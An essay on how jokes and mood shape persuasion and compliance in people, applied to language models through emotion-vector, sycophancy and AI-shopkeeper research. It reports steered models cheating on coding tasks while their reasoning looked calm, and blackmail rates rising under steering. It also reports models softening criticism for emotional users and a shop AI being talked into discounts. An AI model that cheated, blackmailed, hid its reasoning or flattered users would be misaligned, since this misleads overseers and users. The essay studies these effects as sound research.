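Remembering a great view, which evoked awe, made people happier than remembering a joke, which evoked amusement. But awe made people harder to persuade with weak arguments, while amusement made them easier to persuade. "Positive mood" is therefore too coarse a category to predict how people will treat an argument. Griskevicius and colleagues point out that earlier researchers had usually created good moods with funny videos, small gifts or happy memories, which produce the kinds of emotion that reduced scrutiny in this study. The older finding that happy people scrutinize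 arguments less may be about amusement and a few related emotions.

Amusement made the weak arguments more persuasive but had no noticeable effect on the strong ones. Neither distraction nor general goodwill seems to explain this, because distraction should have made the strong arguments less persuasive and goodwill should have made both kinds more persuasive.

The evidence from the second experiment is weaker. The effect of amusement fell short of statistical significance. Every essay was also weak, so the result can't distinguish lower scrutiny from goodwill or trust in the Harvard professor. The amusing story also disgusted some readers, who rated their disgust at 3.23 out of 6 on average, compared with 0.70 for the laundry story. Disgust can make people rely more on rules of thumb, so it may have contributed to the result.

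Griskevicius and colleagues also tried to find out why amusement had this effect, but could not. They expected amused readers to feel less responsible and therefore take less care. Amused readers did feel less responsible, but people who felt less responsible tended to like the proposal less, which worked against the effect. Some theories predict that people think less when they feel more certain, but amusement made people feel less certain about the situation in the story. Amused readers listed about as many thoughts about the essay as neutral readers did, and the balance of favorable and unfavorable thoughts did not differ significantly, so amusement did not visibly stop people from raising objections.

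### Jokes that do not simply cheer people up

The students in these experiments recalled or read something funny and then considered an unrelated proposal. Many jokes in real messages cause more mixed feelings. A joke about redundancies may both amuse and worry a listener, and satire can mix enjoyment with malice or shame. Research on ambivalence suggests that mixed feelings make people think harder, so such humor could increase scrutiny instead of reducing it. This is a serious objection to predicting the effects of humor from studies of good mood, since many researchers chose their materials to be as cheerful as possible.

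Results can also differ when the joke is part of the message. In a laboratory experiment on print advertisements for an everyday product, incidental humor improved people's attitudes when the arguments were weak and worsened them when the arguments were strong. This is closer to the pattern expected from distraction than to the one Griskevicius and colleagues found, in which amusement did not change the effect of strong arguments. The difference may arise because a joke inside an advertisement can distract people as well as amuse them.

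Mood may also have smaller effects than the early experiments suggest. Researchers have retested a related finding, that argument strength matters more to people who enjoy thinking. FORRT's *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion*, an entry in a catalog of repeated studies, describes an attempt with 2,365 participants. Strong arguments were more convincing than weak ones, but the gap did not reliably depend on how much people enjoyed thinking. *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat* reports another attempt, with 1,219 participants in nine places, which found that the gap did depend on this, but much less than in the study it repeated. Neither project tested mood, but the mood experiments looked for the same type of result, often with about ten people in each group, so they may well exaggerate it too.

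### What could stand in for a mood

A model may have internal activity that corresponds to emotions and affects what it does, even though nothing earlier in the day has put it in a good mood before a customer writes. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for such activity in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*.

They began with 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate", and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each, in which a character felt that emotion. They fed the stories back to the model and recorded its internal activity. Each emotion vector is essentially a difference between two averages:

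*emotion vector = average activity in stories about that emotion − average activity across all the emotions*

The researchers also removed patterns that appeared in emotionally neutral text. The resulting vectors responded to meaning, not only to emotional words. For example, when a user mentioned taking a painkiller, the fear vector became more active as the dose rose to dangerous levels, although the rest of the message stayed the same.

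To test whether the vectors influence the model, Sofroniew and colleagues had it choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64. They gave each activity an Elo score, like a chess rating, based on how often the model chose it. Then they strengthened one emotion vector while the model read half of the activities, a method called steering. The "blissful" vector raised the scores of those activities by an average of 212 points, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if the model had chosen an activity over another half the time, it would choose it about 77% of the time with "blissful" and about 15% with "hostile".

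These effects on preferences are large, but they resemble the goodwill described earlier, which raises ratings of everything. They don't show whether the model would weigh arguments less carefully. Sofroniew and colleagues also report that emotion vectors influence how often the model behaves sycophantically. That finding is closer to the question of humor, but a sycophantic model might be equally generous to good and bad work.

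Such a vector may affect the model's behavior without showing in its words. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), the company's summary of the research, describes programming tasks that the model could pass only by cheating. Steering with the "desperate" vector made the model cheat more, sometimes while its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical. The tone of an assistant's reply to a joke, whether playful or solemn, may therefore not show if the joke affected its judgment.

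### A feeling that lasts only as long as the text

Human mood carries over from one situation to the next, so a person who has watched a comedy and forgotten most of it can still be cheerful when asked for an opinion on fees. Sofroniew and colleagues found no evidence of such a lasting mood in the model. Its emotion vectors mostly track the emotion relevant to the current passage or the words about to come. Anthropic explains that if the model writes a sad character into a story, the vectors track that character's emotions for a while and may then return to tracking those of the assistant.

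Earlier text can still affect a model's later activity. Sofroniew and colleagues gave the model a message from someone planning an anniversary party, and changed only whether the marriage had been "really hard" or "really good" lately. In the later stages of processing, the vector for happiness was more active in the "good" version while the model processed the same sentences about the party, and the difference was pronounced just before it began its reply. A joke at the start of a conversation might similarly affect how the model processes a later argument.

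This is still a weak analogy to a mood, because the influence comes from text the model can consult again. A person could stay cheerful after forgetting the joke, but its effect on the model should vanish completely if someone deleted it from the conversation, along with every reply it had influenced.

The missing mood may matter less than it seems, since people also react to emotional cues that don't change their mood. Soldat argues in *Colors, Smiles, and Frowns*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Alberta, that such outside cues can change people's responses to a persuasive message much as a mood would. A joke could be such a cue for a model that has learned to associate joking with situations where nobody checks the details. Post-training could weaken that association. Anthropic reports that post-training made Claude Sonnet 4.5's vectors for "gloomy" and "reflective" more active and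 the one for "enthusiastic" less active.

Of the three explanations of the human effect, the signal explanation fits a model best, because text can indicate that all is well just as a feeling can. Capacity was the weakest explanation even in people, and a model doesn't have a small working memory for pleasant thoughts to fill. Mood protection requires a wish to stay happy. The model did prefer activities that made its positive vectors more active, but choosing a pleasant task is different from avoiding an unpleasant argument that it has already received in full.

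### The case against "functional emotions"

Sofroniew and colleagues call what they found "functional emotions", meaning patterns of behavior modeled on human emotion and driven by these internal representations. They do not claim that the model feels anything. Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, think even "functional" overstates it. They accept that steering changes behavior; in one test, it raised the rate of blackmail from 22% to 72%. But they argue that emotions have two functions and that the model shows only part of one.

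Emotions help people interpret situations. The model also does this to some extent, since its emotion vectors respond to context. Goldenberg and Gross object that each vector is too consistent. Brain studies have not found a reliable pattern of activity for each human emotion, and the same emotion can look different from one person or occasion to the next. A fixed vector for fear therefore seems to them more like knowledge of what fear means than a state of fear. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because some of the human variation is between brains and this research examined a single model. Their point about variation between occasions is still a good one.

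Emotions also reorganize how people think. Fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares someone to act, and these changes last for a while. Goldenberg and Gross argue that nothing similar happens in the model, because its sequence of calculations stays the same whichever vectors are active, and a vector affects the output in the same way as any other feature of the context.

This second objection is the important one for persuasion. When amusement makes people less careful with arguments, it changes how they process a message. A vector that only made the next word more cheerful could raise agreement without changing how the model processes the message. But a fixed sequence of calculations can give different weight to different parts of a text, so the model's design doesn't rule out a change in scrutiny. Goldenberg and Gross say they would be more convinced by evidence of interpretable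 changes in processing, such as changes in attention or the type of response.

The argument-strength test could provide evidence of that kind. An experimenter would run it on a model while strengthening a vector for amusement, awe or contentment, and again with no steering. If amusement raised agreement only with the weak arguments, as it did among the students who remembered a joke, the model would be weighing the arguments differently and not just showing goodwill. Awe is a particularly useful comparison because if every pleasant vector had the same effect, the model would be responding to pleasantness in general, which is not what people do.

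The model should also rate the arguments separately from the proposal. Happy students knew which arguments were weak but ignored this when judging the proposal, so a model that correctly rates an argument as weak might still accept its conclusion.

Researchers can already steer models in related ways. According to the technology news site The Decoder, Anthropic's work on "persona vectors", which it tested on small open models from the Qwen and Llama families, also produced a vector for humor. But that vector makes a model behave humorously, which may not be the same as making it amused. Strong steering could also damage the model's reasoning in general, so the experiment would need a control that uses an equally strong vector unrelated to emotion.

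A simpler version, which needs no access to the model's internal activity, would put the same joke either before or after the argument. A typical chatbot processes text in order, so a joke that comes first can affect how the model represents the argument, while one that comes last can affect only how the model uses that representation. This roughly matches the difference between putting people in a good mood before they hear a message and doing so after they hear it but before they give an opinion. If the human result held for language models, the joke would shrink the gap in persuasiveness between strong and weak arguments when it came first and widen it when it came last. A general tendency to be nicer to people who joke would not produce that reversal.

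## Good mood, liking and agreeing to requests

A shop assistant may think "it's Tuesday" is a poor reason for a discount but still take ten percent off because the customer is pleasant and the socks are cheap. Experiments on argument strength can't detect this because participants only rate a proposal and don't have to give anything up. Research on bargaining, tipping and favors is closer to this situation because the listener has to pay, help or refuse.

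### A pet frog and a second-hand wardrobe

Rod Martin's textbook *The Psychology of Humor* (2007) describes a 1981 experiment by Karen O'Quin and Joel Aronoff in which participants played buyers haggling over the price of a painting. The seller, who secretly worked for the experimenters, made one offer either plainly or with a joke: "my final offer is $100, and I'll throw in my pet frog." Buyers who heard the joke agreed to a higher final price, on average.

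O'Quin and Aronoff's analysis indicated that liking the seller more did not by itself account for the effect. After seeing the result, they suggested that the joke let buyers save face. A seller who jokes doesn't seem to take the contest very seriously, so a buyer can give way without feeling beaten. *Practical Humor*, a chapter on humor at work and in business, offers a different explanation, also after the fact, that the frog joke implies the two sides are so close on price that they needn't fight over the last few dollars.

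A more recent experiment again suggests that friendliness matters. Garnier, Hamstra and colleagues (2024), in *A little humor goes a long way*, asked 589 people to imagine selling a wardrobe on an online marketplace. A buyer offered less than the asking price, with or without a joke. The joke raised acceptance from 62% to 82%, cutting refusals by about half. If the groups were the same size, the effect is an r of about .22, compared with .13 for humor's average effect on persuasion.

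Sellers found the joking buyer friendlier and no more impertinent, although Garnier and colleagues had thought a stranger's joke might seem impertinent, especially in writing, where nobody can see a smile. In their analysis, this friendliness appeared to explain the extra acceptances. The study is the closest human parallel to a customer typing a joke to a shop's chatbot, but the wardrobe sale was imaginary. No seller lost any money, so people may have been more generous than they would be in a real sale.

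The two experiments had different results for liking, possibly because the participants were in different situations. O'Quin and Aronoff's buyers were competing with another person, so giving way could feel like losing. The wardrobe sellers read one message and said yes or no, so agreeing was less of a threat to their pride. A seller can also think someone is friendly, and so expect an easy sale, without liking them much.

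### Trust, closeness and a joke too far

Humor can be useful in a negotiation even when it doesn't win a concession. *Practical Humor* describes an experiment by Kurtzberg, Naquin and Belkin (2009) on negotiation by email. Starting with humor led to more trust, more satisfaction and a more equitable deal. *Can humor make you a better negotiator?*, a blog post, describes a similar experiment in which some pairs began with one negotiator sending the other an inoffensive cartoon about negotiating. These pairs made 15% larger profits than pairs who went straight to business.

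Trust can increase profits for both sides when they have several things to trade, because each can admit what it cares about most. With a simple discount, however, every dollar the customer saves is a dollar the shop loses. The frog and the wardrobe are therefore stronger evidence about the socks than the cartoon is. But the blog post also reports that people who had received the cartoon made less extreme offers when there was little room to bargain.

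The joke can even be unkind, as long as its target is someone else. In *Sticks and Stones*, Bitterly, Yip and Schweitzer used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some tokens and both get nothing if the other player rejects the split. Before proposing a split, participants received a message from their partner, who was working for the experimenters.

The researchers had deliberately misspelled "message" as "massage" at the top of the screen. In one version, the partner made fun of the experimenter's spelling before asking for an offer, and in the other, the partner only asked for an offer. The joke raised the average offer from 5.4 tokens to 6.0 and ratings of closeness from 1.2 to 2.3. In another experiment, an offensive joke lowered the average offer from 5.1 tokens to 4.3.

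Bitterly and colleagues found that closeness helped explain the higher offers. But they also theorize that aggression makes a negotiator seem less willing to compromise, and people who fear their offer will be rejected have a selfish reason to offer more. The control message was very curt, so a friendly line about the weather might have raised offers too.

A separate experiment in *The Interpersonal Consequences Of Humor* (Bitterly, 2018) measured how much a joke changes impressions. A presenter recommending a university writing center admitted to writing badly, either seriously or with an ungrammatical joke about learning to write "gooder". The joke raised ratings of the presenter's warmth from 5.29 to 6.04, a large change of about 0.7 standard deviations, but nobody in the audience had to give the presenter anything. The joke also made the presenter seem more competent, so this experiment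 doesn't isolate the effect of warmth either.

Jokes can affect how much people tip, even without any bargaining. In a study published in 2002, the psychologist Nicolas Guéguen had the staff of a French bar bring some customers a joke on a card with the bill. Others got a card with an advertisement, or no card. Customers who got the joke tipped more often and left larger tips. The comparison with the advertisement makes it less likely that any printed card would have had the same effect. The study doesn't show whether the joke put customers in a better mood, made them like the server more or made them want to repay a small treat.

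### Good mood without a joker

To test the effect of mood alone, researchers have to cheer people up without making them like the person who asks for help. In 1972, Alice Isen and Paula Levin did this by leaving a dime in the coin return of some public telephones. When callers came out, a woman working for the experimenters dropped a folder of papers in front of them. Fourteen of the 16 people who had found a dime helped her pick up the papers, compared with one of the 25 who hadn't.

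This is an r of about .85, which is hard to believe as the effect of finding ten cents. Blevins and Murphy in 1974, and Weyant and Clark in 1977, repeated the experiment and did not find the effect. In the German telephone study described earlier, finding a coin also left overall agreement to a stranger's request almost unchanged.

Mood still seems to matter, even if the dime study is poor evidence for it. A 1988 meta-analysis by Michael Carlson, Ventura Charlin and Norman Miller found that people in a good mood generally help more, and compared six explanations for this. For instance, a good mood might make people think better of others, or they might not want to spoil the feeling by being unkind.

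Wanting to be kind is different from doing whatever someone asks. In another experiment in the 1972 paper, Isen and Levin gave cookies to some students in a library, then asked for volunteers for a psychology experiment. Students who got cookies were more willing than the others to help people in the experiment, but less willing to distract and annoy them.

The effect of mood also depends on how the request is made. Joseph Forgas (1998) put students in a university library in a good or bad mood, then had a stranger ask them for some paper, either politely or impolitely. Students in a good mood judged the request more favorably and were more willing to grant it, and mood mattered most when the request was impolite. Forgas argued that people answer a conventional request almost automatically, while an odd or rude one makes them stop and think, which gives their mood more chance to affect the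 answer.

Amusement from an unrelated source has a modest effect on decisions about money. In *Humor Affects Fairness Considerations in the Gain and Loss Contexts*, participants looked at funny or plain pictures, then accepted or rejected offers in an ultimatum game. Overall, they accepted 64.3% of offers after the funny pictures and 61.7% after the plain ones. The pictures made a difference only when the players were splitting a gain (67.6% against 61.9%), not a loss.

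These pictures had nothing to do with the person making the offer, so gratitude or liking for them can't explain the difference. The effect was under 3 percentage points overall and under 6 at its largest, compared with 20 for the joke about the wardrobe. The tasks differ too much for a precise comparison, but the gap suggests that a joke from the person asking does more than put the listener in a good mood.

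### Four reasons to say yes to a joker

A joke could lead to agreement by improving the listener's mood, making them like the joker, making them feel slightly indebted, or making a refusal awkward. These routes are easy to confuse because one good joke may do all four, but they lead to different predictions.

| Route | What could work instead of a joke | When the effect should disappear |
|---|---|---|
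| Better mood | A coin, a sunny day | The listener's mood returns to normal |
| Liking | A compliment, a shared hobby | Someone else makes the request |
| Repayment | A free cookie, a small favor | The listener has already returned the favor |
| Awkward refusal | Asking in front of friends | The listener can refuse without facing anyone |

The psychologist Robert Cialdini studied the techniques of marketers, fundraisers and salespeople, and listed liking and reciprocity as two of six separate principles of persuasion. A 1971 experiment by Dennis Regan shows why they should be separate. After a stranger bought them a soft drink, people bought more raffle tickets from him, even if they didn't like him. Someone who tells a good joke might similarly get a discount from an assistant that finds them tiresome, though a joke is much less clearly a gift than a drink is.

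The awkwardness explanation includes O'Quin and Aronoff's proposal that a joke helps the listener save face. After a joke, agreeing looks like good humor instead of weakness, and a flat refusal looks stiff. The wardrobe sellers answered an imaginary stranger in writing, which should have made refusing easy, but the joke still had a large effect. Awkwardness therefore can't fully explain that result.

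Mood is the least plausible way for a joke to make a language model more likely to agree to a request. Researchers can change a model's preferences by strengthening its emotion vectors, but a single joke may activate those vectors much less, and the model has no lasting mood to carry over to the next request. It is a little more plausible that the model would agree as if returning a favor. A model has no use for a joke as a gift, but its training text includes many examples of people returning favors.

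A model also has no reputation to protect with a single customer, though it may have learned that a blunt no after a joke sounds rude. Most shop assistants struggle to think of a witty refusal on the spot, but a chatbot can write one in a second, such as "The socks would love to be cheaper, but the owner won't let them." If jokes win agreement by making refusal awkward, a model that jokes well might be harder to talk into a discount than one that doesn't, because it could refuse while keeping the tone light.

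Of the ways humor could increase compliance, liking depends least on capacities that a model lacks. The model only has to respond to friendly messages with friendly answers, which both stages of training could teach it to do, and doesn't have to enjoy anyone's company. Liking would not increase compliance if the model can be friendly without becoming more likely to agree to a request, as a good shop assistant can.

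### The user's mood and the model's judgment

In the experiments with coins and cookies, the person in the good mood was the one deciding whether to help. Most research on emotion in prompts instead varies how the user seems to feel. A customer's joke might both activate something like amusement in the model and indicate that the customer is probably in good spirits. The second effect is easier to study, because a researcher only has to add a sentence about the user.

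In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) presented Reddit posts to seven models in different ways. In one post, a juror recognized the defendant as a bully from college, told nobody and pushed the other jurors toward a conviction. Asked to evaluate the narrator's actions, a model called them highly unethical. When the same post came as a user's own message, the model said the experience must have been surprising and intense, and mentioned more gently that jurors should be impartial. When the researchers added a note that the user had been sad lately, the model wrote that some satisfaction was understandable.

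The researchers used 200 posts in which people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They showed the model each post twice, once as somebody else's story and once as a message from the user, and compared its answers. Another model, GPT-4.1, labeled the answers, and its labels agreed substantially with those of human raters.

| Model | Judged the narrator wrong | Withheld that judgment from the user |
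|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.0% of posts | 27.7% |
| GPT-5 | 71.5% of posts | 40.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87.5% of posts | 46.3% |

These three include the models with the lowest and highest withholding rates of the seven. Claude withheld about 52 of its 188 critical judgments, and Llama about 81 of 175. The reverse change, from approval to criticism, was rare, and Claude never made it.

Sycophancy may not explain all of the missing criticism. The prompt for the outside story told the model to assess the narrator, while the user's version gave no such instruction beyond the post itself, so the model may have criticized less because it was asked less directly. Any reply that did not imply wrongdoing also counted as approval, even if it only avoided the subject.

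The comparison between moods avoids this problem, because the post and the way of asking stayed the same. Li and colleagues added a line saying that the user had recently been in one of seven states. Every state increased the average rate at which models withheld criticism, compared with not mentioning the user's mood. Loneliness increased it most, by 12.9 percentage points, followed by distress at 10.3. Joy increased it least, by 7.8 points. Contentment, another of the seven states, must have increased it by between 7.8 and 10.3 points.

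Joy produced about three-fifths of the effect of loneliness, even though happy people seem to need less protection from criticism. Much of the leniency may therefore come from the model receiving any personal detail about the user. Li and colleagues did not test this with a neutral detail, such as a recent move to a new apartment. The difference of about 5 points between joy and loneliness is better evidence that models respond to which emotion the user has.

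Models varied widely. Gemini 2.5 Flash withheld 17.1 to 25.0 points more criticism when a mood was mentioned, and the increase was significant for all seven moods. Claude changed little when the mood appeared in the background instructions, but it withheld 16.0 points more when users mentioned their own distress in the conversation. Jokes also normally appear in the user's message, so tests that put the mood in the background instructions may underestimate how strongly some models would react to a joke.

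A second set of 400 posts, each defending an unpopular opinion, suggests that cheerful users may get more outright agreement. When no mood was given, models often judged these opinions partly right. When the user was sad or distressed, they tended to take no position instead, and they generally agreed outright less often. When the user was happy, optimistic or content, they also took no position more often, but they tended to agree outright more often too.

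That difference matters for requests because agreeing with a cheerful customer is closer to granting a discount than sympathizing with a sad one and then changing the subject. However, Li and colleagues measured softened judgments, not favors, so their results don't show whether the same models would have given anything away. All seven models also date from 2025 or earlier.

Different jokes suggest different moods. A customer who makes a pun about socks seems cheerful, while someone who submits a clumsy poem and jokes that they've failed at everything else this year may seem lonely or distressed. If the model then scores the poem generously, it could be responding to the apparent unhappiness rather than the humor, and the same remark made seriously might raise the score even more.

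### Warmth on the model's side

A model's friendliness may matter as much as the user's. Li and colleagues describe experiments by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) on factual questions. Personal remarks from users, including expressions of sadness, made models less accurate and more likely to agree with a false belief the user had stated. Training the models to be warmer made both problems worse.

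This is some of the most direct evidence that current training methods don't separate warmth from judgment. Training for a kind tone also changed the answers, even though a developer might want a kind assistant to be just as firm about facts. The sock shop owner who chooses an especially warm assistant may also get one that is easier to talk into things. This evidence doesn't show that a joke would have the same effect as sadness. A joke mostly invites another joke, while sadness invites comfort, and agreeing with someone is an easy way to comfort them.

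Jokes can also be expected to affect models differently because some models give in to requests more easily than others. Shop assistants vary in the same way, and a joke may work only on those who give in easily. Developers set much of this tendency in training, and they can change it from one release to the next without changing how well the model understands jokes.

### Discounts at the office shop

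The model running a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office was instructed to make a profit and told that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Employees still talked it into giving discounts, and it then let many other customers use those discounts to get their own prices reduced. Anthropic suspects that training the model as a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant such requests immediately.

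Some customers joked with the model, but Anthropic does not report that the jokes won the discounts. Customers also argued, kept asking and tried to trick the model. During a vote to name the shop's new AI manager, for example, one employee proposed "Big Dawg", and another convinced the shopkeeper, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for it. Someone then suggested changing the name to "Big Mihir", and the shopkeeper ended up announcing that an employee called Mihir was the actual chief executive. The exchange was playful, but the false claim about votes may have influenced the shopkeeper more than the silly names did.

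The model refused the same employees when they ordered sensitive items or asked for instructions for making harmful substances. It gave in mostly on money, where the cost to anyone seemed small and no firm rule applied. We would expect this pattern if friendly pressure works on models, but also if the model simply gives discounts to anyone who asks.

The shop's second phase makes that simpler explanation more likely. Anthropic added an AI manager, which set a minimum profit margin of 50% and had to approve the shopkeeper's financial decisions, including any lenient treatment of customers. The manager refused over a hundred requests for leniency but approved about eight times as many, or roughly 89% of the total. A joke could therefore have raised the approval rate by at most 11 percentage points.

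Those requests came from another AI agent, so leniency did not depend on a charming customer asking directly. The manager ran on the same underlying model as the shopkeeper and seems to have shared its weaknesses. Discounts fell after the manager was added, but the shop still gave money away in other forms, as refunds tripled and store credits doubled.

Even the fall in discounts is hard to explain. Anthropic also used newer models, improved the shopkeeper's instructions, gave it better tools and let it see what each item had cost, and employees grew tired of pressing it for deals. Because the shop had no comparison without jokes, it is evidence that a model gives too much away, but not that humor makes it give more.

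One remedy for models resembles the advice given to human sellers. IÉSEG's *Online marketplaces*, an article from the business school behind the wardrobe experiment, recommends that sellers decide on the lowest price they will accept before negotiating. A seller with a fixed limit can enjoy a buyer's joke without having to decide how much of a discount it deserves. Anthropic likewise found that making the shopkeeper check prices and delivery times before answering was one of its most useful changes. For a model, a limit in the shop's software would be safer still, because the checkout system would reject a lower price however charming the buyer was.

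### How much a friendly joke might add

Friendliness is the most likely of the four routes to carry over to models, because it does not require a lasting mood, a gift the model can use or a reputation it might lose. There is also some direct evidence. When Meincke and colleagues tested liking on three models, praise raised compliance by seven percentage points. Favors raised it by the same amount, so repayment remains a possible route, but a customer's joke is usually more like a friendly remark than a favor.

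Seven points is probably nearer the top of the likely range than the middle. Praise is meant to be friendly, whereas a joke may be friendly, neutral or slightly hostile, and the ultimatum game shows that a bad joke can cost the person telling it money. The 20-point rise in the wardrobe experiment is a poor guide to harder requests, because most sellers were already willing to accept the offer. A model firmly instructed not to give discounts starts from a much lower rate of agreement.

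If a typical joke had half the effect of praise, which is a guess, it might raise the share of such requests that a model grants from 19% to about 22.5%. A researcher would need about 2,100 conversations with the joke and 2,100 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. The effect could be larger for small favors that the model is free to grant or refuse, and close to zero for requests that it almost always grants or almost always refuses.

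The timing could easily outweigh the joke's effect, since an ordinary exchange before the request made all of Jordan's models less likely to comply. Putting the joke and the request in the same message, as the buyer of the wardrobe did, would avoid that drop in compliance.

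## Jokes, play and messages not taken seriously

The wardrobe buyer put a joke and a real offer in the same message, and many sellers accepted. Sometimes the joke is harder to separate from the request. If a customer writes "Surrender a tenth of the booty or I'll keelhaul your sock drawer", a shop assistant may enjoy the line without treating it as a request.

Humor can weaken a message in this way even when the listener likes the joke and pays close attention to it. But a listener who thinks "none of this is serious" may dismiss a rule as easily as a claim, so a joke could make the assistant either less or more likely to give the discount.

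### Listening closely and setting the message aside

*All Joking Aside* (2007), by Robin Nabi, Emily Moyer-Gusé and Sahara Byrne, reports two studies of how people process comedy about social issues. The studies had 212 and 204 student participants and used material from the comedians Bill Maher and Chris Rock. Humor was associated with closer processing of the message and less counterarguing, both of which should have made the comedian more persuasive. But it was also associated with more message discounting, the tendency to treat a message as only a joke, with no bearing on what one should think about the issue.

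These students processed the message more closely, which doesn't fit well with the idea that jokes work by distraction, because a distracted audience should take in less. They seem to have followed the comedian carefully without looking for faults.

The invented numbers below show how discounting could cancel the benefits of an attentive, uncritical audience. The effect on opinion is supporting thoughts minus objections, with the result multiplied by the weight the listener gives the message.

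| Invented example | Supporting thoughts | Objections | How much the message counts | Effect on opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious message | 5 | 4 | Fully | +1 |
| Funny message, taken seriously | 6 | 2 | Fully | +4 |
| Funny message, discounted | 6 | 2 | One quarter | +1 |

An experimenter who measured only opinions would conclude that the joke had no effect. This may be partly why satire makes people feel better than regular news does but doesn't reliably persuade them.

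Discounting would also be easy to mistake for distraction in an argument-strength test. If people give every message a quarter of its usual weight, strong arguments help less and weak arguments hurt less, so the gap between them shrinks, as it does when people are distracted. To tell the two apart, an experimenter could ask people to recall and rate the arguments. Distracted people should do badly, while people who discounted the message should do well, because they understood it and chose not to use it.

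As with the coffee posts, people who already agreed with the message may have found the jokes funnier, and they would also have had fewer objections. Prior agreement can't easily explain the discounting, though, because people have little reason to dismiss a message they agree with.

Discounting part of a message is sometimes right. If a customer says they've worn through nine million pairs of the shop's socks, the assistant should ignore the number but still understand that the customer shops there often and the socks don't last.

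### Making a serious problem seem small

A joke can also make its subject seem less serious. Public-interest advertisements traditionally try to frighten or sadden people into wearing seat belts or giving to charity. *Using Humor to "Sell" Good Life Choices* (Schiro, 2016) reports four studies in which funny versions of such advertisements trivialized the message compared with serious ones. One set of advertisements used funny or serious tombstone inscriptions to warn people about texting while driving.

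The advertisements' attempts at humor trivialized the message even when people didn't find them funny, so the effect can't depend entirely on amusement, which a model may not have.

Funnier advertisements were also more likable, and people found likable advertisements more persuasive. At high levels of humor, this could make up for the trivialization. A feeble joke is therefore the worst choice, since it makes the problem seem smaller without making the advertisement much more likable. Schiro concludes that funny campaigns may still be worthwhile because people share them and they can reach a larger audience, but not because they are more persuasive.

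The same thing could happen to a complaint. If a customer whose new socks arrived with holes in them writes that the ventilation is excellent, a model that treats the complaint as trivial might send a witty reply instead of a refund. The risk is greater when someone jokes about a symptom, for example by saying that their left arm has gone numb, so they've decided to become right-handed. No study here has measured whether models judge such a message less urgent than a plain description of the same symptom, but this would be easy to test.

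Trivialization hurts the person joking in both cases, because they need the model to take a problem seriously. But someone joking to get the model to break a rule may benefit if the situation seems less serious.

### How play suspends the usual rules

In *A Theory of Play and Fantasy* (1955), the anthropologist Gregory Bateson explained the play frame using monkeys he had watched pretend to fight at a zoo. When one monkey playfully nips another, the nip stands for a bite but doesn't mean what a bite would mean, and neither monkey treats it as an attack. Bateson argued that this is possible only if animals can exchange some signal that amounts to "this is play".

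The pirate's demand for booty works in much the same way. It has the form of a threat, but a shop assistant who called the police would have misunderstood it. Bateson also described a more complicated kind of play in which the participants aren't sure whether they are playing. The sock customer may be creating this uncertainty deliberately, so that they can take the discount if the assistant gives it and say they were joking if the assistant objects.

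Bateson's frame belongs to the exchange between the players, while the psychologist Michael Apter described a state of mind in the individual player. In Apter's reversal theory, people switch abruptly between a serious state, in which they do things to reach some further goal, and a playful one, in which they do things for their own sake. The playful state comes with what Apter called a protective frame, a feeling of being safe from real consequences.

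If a model had something like Apter's playful state, it might suddenly become more likely to give a discount at the message that turned the conversation into a game. If it only responded to the amount of playful text, it might become slightly more likely to do so with each message.

According to the benign violation theory, which Peter McGraw and Caleb Warren proposed in *Benign Violations* (2010), people are amused when something seems wrong and harmless at the same time. *Humor, Comedy, and Consumer Behavior* (Warren, Barsky and McGraw, 2018) lists a wide range of things that can count as violations, including the physical threat in slapstick, an insult, odd clothing, and wordplay that breaks the rules of language.

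A violation can seem harmless to someone who doesn't care much about the norm it breaks. McGraw and Warren had people read about a church that raffled off a Hummer SUV. People who didn't go to church were more likely to be amused than those who did. By the same logic, a joke about breaking the discount rule should be funnier to an assistant who thinks the rule is silly than to the owner who wrote it.

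The theory explains what people find funny, but doesn't by itself predict what they will do next. Warren and colleagues suggest that the feeling of harmlessness can spread to unrelated decisions. For example, a funny story might make breaking a diet seem harmless. Similarly, a joke that has nothing to do with discounts could make an exception to the discount rule look harmless.

However, on their account, a joke can also make people notice something wrong in a situation that had seemed normal. A customer who asks for ten percent off "for services to ankles" draws attention to the lack of a good reason for the discount. Warren and colleagues accordingly list two opposing effects of humor on persuasion. It makes the audience less critical, but it also makes the message seem less important.

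### Jokes that release what is already there

The best-developed account of how jokes loosen rules concerns prejudice. In *Social Consequences of Disparagement Humor* (2004), Thomas Ford and Mark Ferguson argue that a joke belittling a group invites listeners to drop their usual critical attitude. Listeners who accept come to see the situation as one in which people tolerate discrimination against that group. Prejudiced people are more likely to accept, and then to use this apparent tolerance as a guide to how they should react.

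Ford and Ferguson's account is about people who are already prejudiced but normally suppress it because others would disapprove. These people take a joke as a sign that nobody will disapprove in that setting. Ford and Ferguson don't claim that a joke makes an unprejudiced listener prejudiced.

In *More Than "Just a Joke"* (2008), Ford and three colleagues had men read sexist jokes, serious sexist statements or neutral jokes, then say how much they would give to a women's organization. After the sexist jokes, men who were more hostile toward women were willing to give less. After the serious statements or the neutral jokes, hostility did not predict the amount. The effect appeared only when the material was both sexist and humorous, which a comparison of sexist jokes with no material at all could not have shown.

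In a second experiment, the men had to cut the budgets of student organizations. After watching sexist comedy sketches, the more hostile men cut more from the women's organization than from the others. Neutral sketches had no such effect. These experiments are closer to compliance than to persuasion, since they measured what the men did with money, not whether their opinion of women had changed.

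Like a prejudice, a language model's tendency to help may be an inclination that a rule holds back. Anthropic suspects this tendency led its shopkeeper to give discounts. If jokes release existing inclinations, they should have the largest effect on requests that a model would grant if nobody had told it not to. A researcher could find those requests by deleting the rule and seeing which ones the model grants. A joke should then affect a request for a discount more than a request for instructions for making a weapon, which the model would refuse with or without a shop owner's rule.

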